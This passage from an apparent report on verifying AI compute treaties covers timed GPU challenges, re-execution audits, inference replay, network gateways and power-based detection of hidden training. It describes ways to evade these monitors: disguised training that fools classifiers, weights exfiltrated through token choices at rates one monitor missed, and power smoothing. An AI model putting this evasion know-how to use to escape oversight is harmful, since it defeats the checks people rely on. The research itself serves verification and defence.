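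This works only if the program is already as fast as the hardware allows and keeps all the chip's processing units busy. Otherwise the prover could write a faster version and use the time saved to cheat. Ivanov and colleagues found that their hand-written machine code ran about 230% faster than what NVIDIA's own tools produced, so a verifier who relied on those tools would have left the prover plenty of time to cheat.

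On an A100 GPU, the check took 0.494 seconds on average and used 99% of the chip's peak performance. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. Adding one do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop raised the shortest time to 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold. They expect a false alarm in about 0.5% of honest checks, or 50 per round of 10,000 chips, and would repeat those checks. But this version left out a defence against one known way of cheating, and adding it lowered performance to 75% of the peak, which leaves spare capacity for an attacker.

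The design also moves some of the trust to another chip. Because delays must be tiny, the verifier's software runs on the same server as the GPU, protected by Intel SGX, which researchers broke in 2025. A treaty verifier would need a better-protected device instead.

### When the prover has other hardware

Every timed challenge assumes that the prover has no faster or additional hardware. Ivanov and colleagues state this assumption and require the check to run on the fastest GPU available. A newer GPU that finishes the task in half the time could answer for two older ones. An identical GPU could answer for its neighbour while the neighbour does something else. Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay to reveal help from another machine, but two servers in one data centre may be much less than a millisecond apart.

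If the verifier challenges all 10,000 registered chips at once, none is free to answer for another. Unregistered GPUs could still help, but if they are no faster than the registered chips, the prover gains little, since it could run the secret work directly on the unregistered GPUs. Much faster unregistered GPUs are a bigger problem because each could answer for several registered chips.

A fingerprint would expose a substitute chip of any speed, if the prover can't simulate the registered chip. But the counter race doesn't show that the rest of the chip is idle, because it uses only a small part of each processing unit at a time. A program that both fingerprinted the chip and fully occupied it would be more useful than either method alone.

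### Three seconds an hour

Suppose such a program exists and works perfectly. Every chip in the cluster of 10,000 receives a challenge once an hour and takes three seconds to answer. A correct, on-time answer shows that this particular chip was present and free for those three seconds. That would restore much of the assurance lost when a key is stolen.

The answer to a challenge doesn't show what the chip did in the other 3,597 seconds of the hour. A prover with copied keys could still sign false workload certificates while the real chips do secret work, stopping only to answer the challenges with correct fingerprints. These hourly interruptions would add only an hour and a half to the 74 days that 1,000 chips need to pass 10²⁵ operations.

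Longer or more frequent challenges slow an honest operator as much as a cheat. If they take up half of the chip's time, the secret run and all the declared work take twice as long. Random timing makes it harder to take a chip away between challenges, but the prover can still pause its secret work whenever a challenge arrives.

Challenging the chips at different times would disrupt a secret run more, because chips in a large training run have to wait for each other. If each of 1,000 chips stopped for three seconds at its own random time every hour, all of them would be available together only about 43% of the time. But a declared run on all 10,000 chips would almost never have every chip available. To let honest training continue, the verifier has to challenge the chips together, which leaves the prover the rest of the hour for a secret run.

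The method of Ivanov and colleagues comes closer to checking the work. After the checksum, the GPU verifies the user's program and starts it directly, so no other program can run in between. The assurance lasts only until that program ends, so the next one needs a new check. In their test, the check took about three and a half times as long as the large matrix multiplication that followed it, and a training run consists of a very large number of such multiplications.

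## Whether declared work can be checked without trusting the chip

A verifier can also check a chip's results without trusting the chip. If the prover declares that certain code and data produced a certain model, the verifier can repeat part of that computation on other hardware and see whether it gets the same numbers. This method, called re-execution, doesn't rely on anything the chip signs, so a copied key doesn't help the prover.

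### Running a sample of the work again

Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. For a training run, the procedure is:

1. The prover saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training. It hashes the code, the settings, the data in order of use and every checkpoint, and sends the verifier the hashes.
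2. The verifier picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The prover brings the files for those segments to a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster hashes the files and confirms that they match the hashes from step 1.
4. The cluster loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

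The prover has to send the hashes before it learns which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise it could compute only those segments correctly and invent the rest. The same procedure works for a finished model, with batches of users' requests and the model's outputs in place of segments.

If 0.1% of segments are false and a recheck exposes every false one it reaches, the inspection formula gives 3,000 rechecks a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing companies that serve language models, gives the same number of checks for a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that exposes only 1% of the cheating. This number doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so the checks add very little computation for a service that answers billions of requests a day.

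Training is harder to check, because a run has far fewer segments. Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for 90 days, each training step takes 10 seconds, and the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. That gives 7,776 segments, so 3,000 rechecks would repeat 39% of the run. Rechecking one segment would take 28 hours on a cluster of 100 similar chips.

A verifier looking for a large secret run needs far fewer checks. If the prover invented 10% of its declared training to hide other work, 29 rechecks would have a 95% chance of finding a false segment, and the 100-chip cluster could finish them in about five weeks. Rules about training data are harder to check this way because a prover might need only one false segment to hide forbidden data.

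### Shavit's proposal and its successors

Researchers first developed this method to settle who had trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer keeps checkpoints as evidence of having done the computing, and a forgery counts as a success only if it costs less than honest training. The verifier re-runs some segments and accepts each one if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the trainer's checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's version of it, and ε is a tolerance for small differences.

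Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to treaties. Each chip's firmware would hash the part of the model in its memory at random moments and save the hash. Inspectors would later collect hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the prover would have to supply a training transcript (the data, settings and checkpoints) that leads to the hashed numbers, and a trusted cluster would re-run parts of it. Shavit estimated that, with 10 million chips worldwide, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. That might take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

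A treaty is a harder setting than an ownership dispute, because a state that trained a model has the true transcript and might pay twice the price of a run to keep the run secret. Someone who steals a model lacks the transcript and gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training. Shavit suggests two precautions. The prover could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when nobody can yet know what numbers they will produce. Every run could also have to start from weights generated by a known random procedure, so that the prover can't pass off one long run as several short ones.

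This design still depends on the chip, because only the firmware's hashes connect the transcript to what the chip ran. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access could defeat the firmware, and relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards. Relying on inspection is a weak point if the prover can copy a key without damaging anything.

Forged transcripts are also a problem. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found vulnerabilities in the original proof-of-learning method and concluded that nobody can make it provably robust without a better theory of how training works. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines re-execution with other tests, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's progress. It claims to address every attack in the proof-of-learning literature up to then, but a state could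 look for new ones. Shavit responds that the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, so a forger has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass.

### Why honest runs disagree

The tolerance ε is necessary because two honest runs of the same program rarely give identical numbers. Computers round after almost every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

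A GPU splits a long sum into many parts and adds them in parallel. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software, the number of chips sharing the work, and how many requests the chip handles in one batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs.

To set a tolerance, the verifier can repeat honest work on every acceptable combination of hardware and software and measure how much the results vary. A tolerance smaller than this variation leads to false accusations, while a larger one lets a cheat make bigger changes without being detected.

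In training, shifts within the tolerance ε can add up. Each recheck starts from the prover's own checkpoint, so it can't detect a shift from earlier segments. A prover who moved the model by slightly less than ε in each of 7,776 segments would pass every check, and the total shift could be thousands of times ε.

### Repeating training exactly

If both runs use the same order of operations, the results can match bit for bit, so the verifier doesn't need to allow for small differences. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning, which is extra training of a finished model. The system saves everything needed to continue the run, including the random-number generator's state and the position in the data. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly.

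They also planted three falsehoods in a 100-step run: a false report of the model's error at step 19, a false report of how much the model had changed at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier chose ten steps at random. It accepted seven, then stopped at step 35 because the recorded change was zero, while repeating the step produced a change of about 0.085. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 exposed the other two falsehoods, and an honest run passed.

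Xia and colleagues tried to shorten audits by checking steps with unusual records more often. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two patterns of wrong training settings, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. They had chosen the sample sizes knowing where the cheating was, which a treaty verifier wouldn't know. A verifier should also be careful about using the prover's records to choose which steps to check, since the prover can write records that look normal.

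Exact repetition made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13 to 50% slower, depending on the length of the training texts. The original run and the repeat also had to use the same type of chip and the same software. The jobs tested were small compared with a run on 10,000 chips.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training can be checked without matching hardware. Anyone can repeat any step of the run on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get exactly the same bits. The software does every sum in the same order on every chip, which makes it somewhat slower. It also fixes the order of the training data, so one machine can repeat a step that a whole cluster performed. Donaghy, Wilcox and their colleagues all work for Gensyn, which makes the software.

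This would let a treaty verifier repeat an NVIDIA cluster's work on chips from another company. But OPEN-1B is far smaller than today's leading models, and Gensyn published everything about it. Donaghy and colleagues also note that a few data points can be enough to plant a back door in a model. They therefore want many volunteers to check individual steps until together they have covered the whole run, but a state that keeps its model secret couldn't use volunteers.

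An earlier paper, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), also dealt with differences between types of GPU. In its method, the trainer works at higher precision and records how it rounded its results, so that an auditor can round the same way. This slows training and takes extra storage, most of it for rounding records that the auditor never uses.

### Checking a model's outputs

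Most of the work in a data centre may be inference, and verifiers have found ways to allow for small differences when they repeat it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can add the same noise and should pick the same token.

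Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, feeds the whole recorded output through the model at once, which in practice often processes tokens three to five times as fast as writing them. At each position, it computes

gap = (score + noise of the verifier's token) − (score + noise of the prover's token)

The gap is zero when the tokens agree, which happened more than 98% of the time. A tiny gap means two tokens were almost tied and rounding could have decided between them, but rounding doesn't explain a large gap. Because one token is weak evidence, the verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

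Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. They set the thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate.

| Change from the declared setup | Tokens needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|
| Model weights stored with 4 bits instead of 16 | About 300 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Less precise working memory | About 1,000 to 5,000 |
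| Slightly more randomness than declared | A few thousand on matching hardware, but not reliable for one model on mixed hardware |

The result for 4-bit weights matters most for a treaty, because a prover could run a 4-bit version of its model, declare the full version, and use the spare computing for secret work. A few hundred tokens, less than a page of text, should be enough to expose that.

Mixed hardware makes checking harder. For the largest of the three models, honest runs on two types of GPU varied so much that small changes could not be distinguished from normal variation. One widely used software package differed from the reference setup about as much as the less precise memory did. The two sides would have to agree in advance which differences count as honest.

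A second method by the same researchers detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. The prover saves compressed samples of the model's internal calculations while it runs, and the verifier compares them with its own. This checks the calculations but not how the software picked the tokens.

A 1% false alarm rate is also too high for continuous monitoring, since a large cluster produces an enormous number of batches. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after every response by

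1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often that happens in honest responses, and λ sets how strongly each response affects the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. If 10% of responses are suspicious, the multiplier averages 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If 30% are suspicious, the score typically passes the alarm level of 200 after about 35 responses.

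The actual monitor averages seven such scores, one for each definition of "suspicious". The chance that it ever flags an honest operator is at most 1%, as long as the users' requests, the model and the software stay similar to those used for calibration. A treaty prover controls the model and software and can influence the requests, so the verifier would have to recalibrate whenever any of these changes.

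### Messages hidden in ordinary outputs

Inference checks prevent a prover from saving much computation, but the prover can still use its outputs to send information. If several tokens would pass as honest, it can encode a message in which one it chooses.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where a hacker steals a company's model by hiding its weights in the model's responses. The company replays the responses to limit how much can leak. Under a treaty, the operator would be the one hiding data, perhaps to get the results of secret work out of a monitored building.

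Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models and found that honest replays disagreed on 0.40 to 1.75% of tokens, with at least one disagreement in 41 to 87% of complete responses. When an attacker who didn't know the seed hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits of data per token, their monitor always detected it, typically after 6 to 14 responses.

An attacker who knew the seed did better. The monitor caught 0.026 bits per token every time on one model, but on another it missed 0.030 bits per token in all 250 test responses. An attacker who knows the seed is the relevant case for a treaty, because a prover who runs the software has the seed. But 250 responses are a tiny sample of what a cluster produces, and a longer test might have caught more.

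They also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule classifies as "dangerous". This flagged 98 to 100% of honest streams and never caught the attacker without the seed. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues hadn't said how to combine results over many responses, but it shows why a verifier can't just raise an alarm at every odd token.

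### Hashing everything at the boundary

For inference, re-execution also needs a reliable record of what to repeat. If the prover supplies both the record and the outputs, it can leave out anything. Shavit's design took the record from the chip. A network tap, a device that copies or hashes the data passing through a cable, can produce this record without relying on the chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" designed for this purpose. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world would pass through one. The design needs no processor that both sides trust. Instead, each side watches the other through passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that send some of the light in a fibre down a second fibre. A splitter has no software to alter, and optical isolators prevent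 the observer from sending anything back.

A packet of data leaving the building would go through these stages:

1. Before the packet arrives, the prover and the verifier prepare random numbers together. Each side's device commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit, with 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, since each had to commit before it knew the other's number.
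2. The gateway cleans the packet's header, the part that tells the network how to handle it. Some header fields can have almost any value, so the prover could use them to send messages. The gateway overwrites these fields with the shared random numbers or with fixed values, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets could also carry a message.
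4. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier on a separate fibre.

A splitter on that separate fibre lets the prover confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. The prover also controls when the hashes go out, so the verifier's equipment can't leak secrets through their timing. The verifier has its own splitter to check that the prover passes the hashes on unchanged.

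The prover stores the original data. When the verifier later picks a hash, the prover has to bring the matching requests and outputs to the checking cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hash and reruns the declared model on the requests.

The storage would be large but affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with every token sent in its own 200-byte packet. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes (200,000 terabytes) of hashes, and the prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes of text. Hard drives for the text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sending several tokens in each packet and hashing packets in groups could reduce both storage totals by orders of magnitude. The prover would also have to pay to guard the archive, because it would contain a year of customers'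 conversations.

They expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months to build, and the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. Commercial hardware, such as that used in stock exchanges, already does most of the individual jobs at the necessary speed.

But this design has not yet been tested as a device. Its designers ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. They write that the complete setup still needs testing, including by specialists who try to defeat it.

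### What still gets out

Cankaya and colleagues don't claim to stop every hidden message. They estimate what a prover could still send from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity:

| Hidden route | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in the model's outputs | About 40 megabits per second |
| Staged hardware failures that cut off a response | About 1 kilobit per day |
| Timing of packets | Not estimated after cleaning, since only the opening and closing of connections remains |

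The choice of tokens is by far the largest route for hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues convert a result from Rinberg and colleagues into 0.1 hidden bits per token and multiply it by 400 million tokens per second. At the resulting rate, a prover could send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. At 0.030 bits per token, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor failed to detect, it would take about eight days. Both figures assume the worst case, in which the prover uses every response from a fully busy cluster, but even with a hundredth of that capacity, the prover could send out the model within a few years.

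Repeating the inference exactly would close most of this route, because any mismatched token would then have no innocent explanation. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference is often exactly repeatable if the hardware, software and batch stay the same. The prover would have to log all three for every response. Cankaya and colleagues also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released software for repeatable inference and claims that it slows inference only slightly.

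Even a perfect gateway would limit only what leaves the building and would not prevent secret computation inside. A prover could train a forbidden model there, keep it there and use it to answer questions. The design puts no limit on hidden messages going in, and answers of only a few words would fit through a very small hidden route out. The design also assumes that no information is sent out by radio or through the power lines, or carried out by a person, which other safeguards would have to ensure.

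### Taps between accelerators

A verifier could also find computation that stays inside the cluster by tapping the cables between the AI chips. Baker and colleagues include network taps among their six layers of verification. Cankaya and colleagues say taps inside the cluster could capture the numbers chips exchange as they work, but in April 2026 they still described this as forthcoming.

| | Taps at the boundary | Taps between accelerators |
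|---|---|---|
| What they record | Requests, responses and files | Partial results that chips exchange |
| Data to handle | About 40 gigabytes per second for 100,000 GPUs | Up to 128 gigabytes per second for each H100 on the wider network, and 900 over NVLink |
| Secret work they could expose | Work whose results leave the site | Work spread across several chips, even if nothing leaves |
| What they miss | Work that stays inside | Work within one chip, or within a server or rack whose internal links have no taps |

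One H100 can exchange more than 20 times as much data over NVLink as the whole 100,000-GPU cluster sends to its users. The prover couldn't store all this for later checks, since even the slower connection could carry 11 petabytes a day for each GPU. It would have to regenerate the data by repeating the computation exactly, or the hashes wouldn't match. Taps between accelerators are therefore harder to use, but a large training run has to send data between many chips, and a verifier with taps there could notice the run as it happens.

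### Who has to trust the checking cluster

Re-execution moves the problem of trust from the prover's 10,000 chips to a much smaller checking cluster. The verifier needs to be sure the prover hasn't rigged the cluster to report a match every time, and the prover needs to be sure the cluster won't leak the model or the data.

Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The verifier at first receives only hashes. The prover later loads the real files for the chosen segments, the cluster runs the comparison and any tests the treaty requires, and only the results leave it. Much of the other work on re-execution protects secrets less. In *ReplayAudit*, the auditor can read the model and the training data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* requires an auditor whom everyone trusts and who may have the model. This could suit a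 company and its customer, but not two rival states.

Hashes can also reveal short messages. If a hash covers a single token, the verifier can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up which one matches. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

The checking cluster will probably contain the same kind of chip as the prover's, because work is easiest to repeat exactly on matching hardware. A back door in those chips would therefore still be a concern. But a hundred chips in a jointly guarded room are much easier to watch than 10,000 in the prover's building, and software like Gensyn's could repeat some of the checks on another company's hardware. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that network taps could control what goes in and out of the checking machines, so nobody would have to trust the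 chips inside.

Cryptography might one day replace the cluster. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the model. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. *IMMACULATE* reduces the work by proving only a small random sample of requests.

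### Accurate but incomplete

Matching rechecks are good evidence that a declaration is accurate, but like attestation, they reveal nothing about chips the prover left out. They also don't show when or where the prover did the work. It could have trained the declared model last year and presented the old transcript as this month's work. Timestamps on the hashes can rule out some of this, since the prover can't commit to a result before it has one, but they don't show how long the work took. If chips declared at 2,000 tokens per second can really produce 2,500, the prover can finish the declared work in 80% of the time and use the chips for something else in the remaining 20%, and every output would still match.

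Cankaya and colleagues argue that after enough successful checks, the verifier can be confident that the cluster had no time for hidden work. That follows only if the declared work would have used the chips' full capacity, which the verifier has to check separately through compute accounting.

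## Whether undeclared work shows in power use and other measurements

Re-execution can't find work that the prover left out of its declarations, but that work still uses electricity. Each operation switches transistors in the chip, using a little energy that arrives through a cable and leaves as heat. A verifier with a meter on the cable can look for undeclared computing. Inspectors could add such sensors to existing data centres without replacing any chips, which Baker and colleagues see as a key advantage.

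Power use also varies with the kind of work. A model in use only passes data forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then an update that applies those changes. These phases load the chip differently, so the current it draws rises and falls in a pattern.

NVIDIA's GPUs report their own power use, but software under the operator's control reads those figures. The operator could invent them, or replay figures recorded while the chip was doing permitted work. A probe clamped around the power cable measures the current from outside. To change that measurement, the operator has to change how much current the chip draws, which usually means changing the work the chip does.

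The verifier can use these measurements to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing or to estimate how much it has done. So far, the evidence is much better for recognising the kind of work.

### Recognising training from the current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a probe on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million measurements per second. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in use and under three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

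The classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work, and then whether it is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Its macro F1, a score that counts both missed and mistaken labels and gives all three classes equal weight, was 0.955.

The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits this phase more than arithmetic does, so the chip draws less power during it. Almost all the useful signal lay below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one measurement in 256, accuracy was still about 95%, so a much slower and cheaper sensor might be enough.

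However, the inference recordings covered only prompt processing. A chatbot also generates answers, which puts a different load on the chip, so the 97% doesn't show how well the method would work on a real service.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four disguises. The detection rates below are given as 95% intervals across the 17 models. The slowdowns come from four of those models and are relative to ordinary training of the whole model.

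| Disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected after training on the other three disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

All four disguises slowed the computation, even when they worked, with losses of speed ranging from 28.1% to 69.3%. If a secret run on 1,000 chips slowed by as much, the minimum time to pass 10²⁵ operations would rise from 74 days to between 103 and 241 days.

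To catch disguise D, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for a single brief update instead of averaging over the whole five seconds. This raised detection to at least 98%. They chose the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms among the 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work, so that result is no evidence that the rule would avoid adding false alarms on other recordings.

A fairer test in the appendix set the threshold on some recordings and counted false alarms on the rest. In that test the rule did add false alarms, by 0.6 for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another, apparently in percentage points. Even no false alarms in 420 independent recordings would show only that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.7%, and these recordings weren't independent, since each workload appeared ten times.

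### Readings from the chip itself

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the GPU's own reports instead of a probe. They collected nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They tested more kinds of hardware than Gargiulo and Kulp did, with 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU in machines with up to eight GPUs.

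Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. Gargiulo and Kulp describe this figure as the average under attack, but Rahman and Tajdari report lower averages for disguises the classifier hadn't seen before. The average was 95.2% for those designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% when they also included those designed by someone who had studied how it worked. On the hardest disguise, detection fell to 42.6%.

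The test had five rounds. In each round, the attacker invented new disguises and the defender then retrained the classifier on them. The retrained classifier always caught disguises it had already seen, but some new ones still got through. A verifier would therefore need to keep updating its classifier and keep the details secret.

Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even when it was disguised in an unfamiliar way. This is encouraging because a training run large enough to matter for a treaty needs many GPUs.

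All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need signed readings, secure boot for the monitoring software and a protected way to read the counters. Signing the readings with a key in the GPU would bring back the problem that an attacker could copy the key. Monfared and colleagues designed their timed tasks to work without such readings.

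An outside meter also measures power use that the GPU doesn't report. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to an ordinary smart plug. Some disguises made the main processor work so hard that the computer, excluding the GPU, drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work. The GPU's own readings didn't show this increase.

### Comparing the current with the declaration

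A verifier can, without knowing every way a prover might disguise undeclared work, record a GPU's supply current during declared work and raise an alarm whenever the current looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters.

The declared work was reading prompts, writing text and sitting idle. Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of that work, and checked a five-second window of current every second. It raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong, so that a single odd window would not trigger one. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

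The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but the true rate could still be as high as six an hour.

The method also depends on accurate recordings of the declared work, which the verifier makes while the prover runs the chip. If the recordings leave out a permitted kind of work, the verifier soon notices because the alarm keeps going off. When the recordings included no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the prover trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect.

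Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and later test the monitor by running hidden training itself. The hidden training in these tests has to closely resemble the declared work, because the monitor that missed the hardest hidden run still caught more than 99% of ordinary training and would have seemed to work in an easy test.

The recordings should also cover several days. In a rough check, a detector based on a few minutes of recordings from one day flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days.

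An alarm from this monitor shows only that the work was undeclared, not whether it involved AI. The alarm was also on almost constantly when the GPU did undeclared work without any AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### 172,800 false alarms a day

As with tamper sensors, continuous monitoring produces many false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs produces 172.8 million windows a day. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the verifier gets 172,800 false alarms a day from an honest prover.

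That rate is optimistic. Kimpson's detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of windows when the chip was idle and 0.6% when it was writing text. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule added 0.6 percentage points, it would produce about a million more false alarms a day. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, comes to about 27,000 a day across the cluster.

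The verifier can't investigate every alarm, but it can count how many each chip produces. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest chip has about 17 alarms a day. If these are independent, an honest chip somewhere in the cluster would reach 45 in a day only about once in 13 years. A chip that secretly trained for half an hour would produce 360 windows of training. Even if the classifier recognised only 48% of them, this would add about 173 alarms, taking the chip well past 45.

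A large secret run would be even more obvious. If 1,000 chips trained all day and the classifier recognised 48% of the windows, it would raise more than 8 million alarms instead of 172,800. If errors are independent, false alarms are mainly a problem for a verifier looking for small or brief violations.

But the errors may not be independent. A classifier that misclassifies one window of an honest program may misclassify every window of it, on every chip that runs it. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, without retraining them. The one trained on examples of disguised training flagged every window of honest prompt processing as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed the hardest hidden run to detect. If 1,000 honest chips processed prompts all day, the first classifier would produce about 17 million false alarms, and counting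 alarms wouldn't distinguish those chips from ones that were training.

Missed training can cluster in the same way as tampering that inspectors never recognise. If a detection rate of 48% means that the classifier always catches some models and always misses others, longer monitoring won't reveal the ones it misses.

When many chips raise alarms together, the verifier could re-run their declared work on trusted hardware and measure the current. If the re-run gives the same pattern, the declared work probably caused the alarms. The verifier can then add that pattern to the recordings of permitted work, as long as this doesn't also make the monitor accept training.

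### Watching a whole data centre

Combining evidence over time also works with a meter on the data centre's main supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of a large training run. The chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. This rhythm drifts when a chip slows down or a network link gets congested. Their method tracks the rhythm by searching for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only gradually.

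In tests on simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator didn't try to hide them. This required a meter that took at least two readings per second.

The most effective of eight hiding methods tested concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of training runs hidden this way and falsely flagged only 0.1% of honest runs.

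A day has 288 five-minute observations. If each gave an independent 27% chance of detection, the method would flag about 78 of them, compared with about three for an honest operator, and almost no run would go undetected. But up to 13% of runs did, which suggests that some runs are harder to detect than others throughout the day. If so, watching those runs for longer would help less than this calculation implies.

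In small training experiments, an operator using this way of hiding also needed 93 to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

Kimpson and colleagues point out that other equipment whose power draw has a similar rhythm could trigger the alarm, and that enough energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal completely. Placing meters closer to the chips would leave less room for such storage, but the verifier would need many more of them.

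### Adding up the computing

So far, the measurements show what kind of work a chip was doing. In compute accounting, the verifier instead asks whether the declared work explains all the computing that the chips could have done. With power meters, the steps are:

1. Meters on every power supply record the total energy *E* used over a period.
2. The verifier estimates the overhead *E*₀, which is the energy for cooling and for keeping idle chips switched on.
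3. The prover declares *C* operations of work, and the verifier re-runs a sample to check that this work is real.
4. The verifier multiplies the declared operations by the energy that each one takes, *r*.
5. It divides any energy left over by the energy of one hidden operation, *r*ₕ:

hidden operations = (*E* − *E*₀ − *rC*) ÷ *r*ₕ

Suppose a chip uses 100 units of energy. Overhead accounts for 20 and declared work for 60, which leaves 20 unexplained. If hidden operations take as much energy per operation as declared ones, the prover could have hidden a third as much work as it declared, or two-thirds as much if they take half the energy.

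But *r* depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. The prover controls all of these, and a power meter can't measure them separately.

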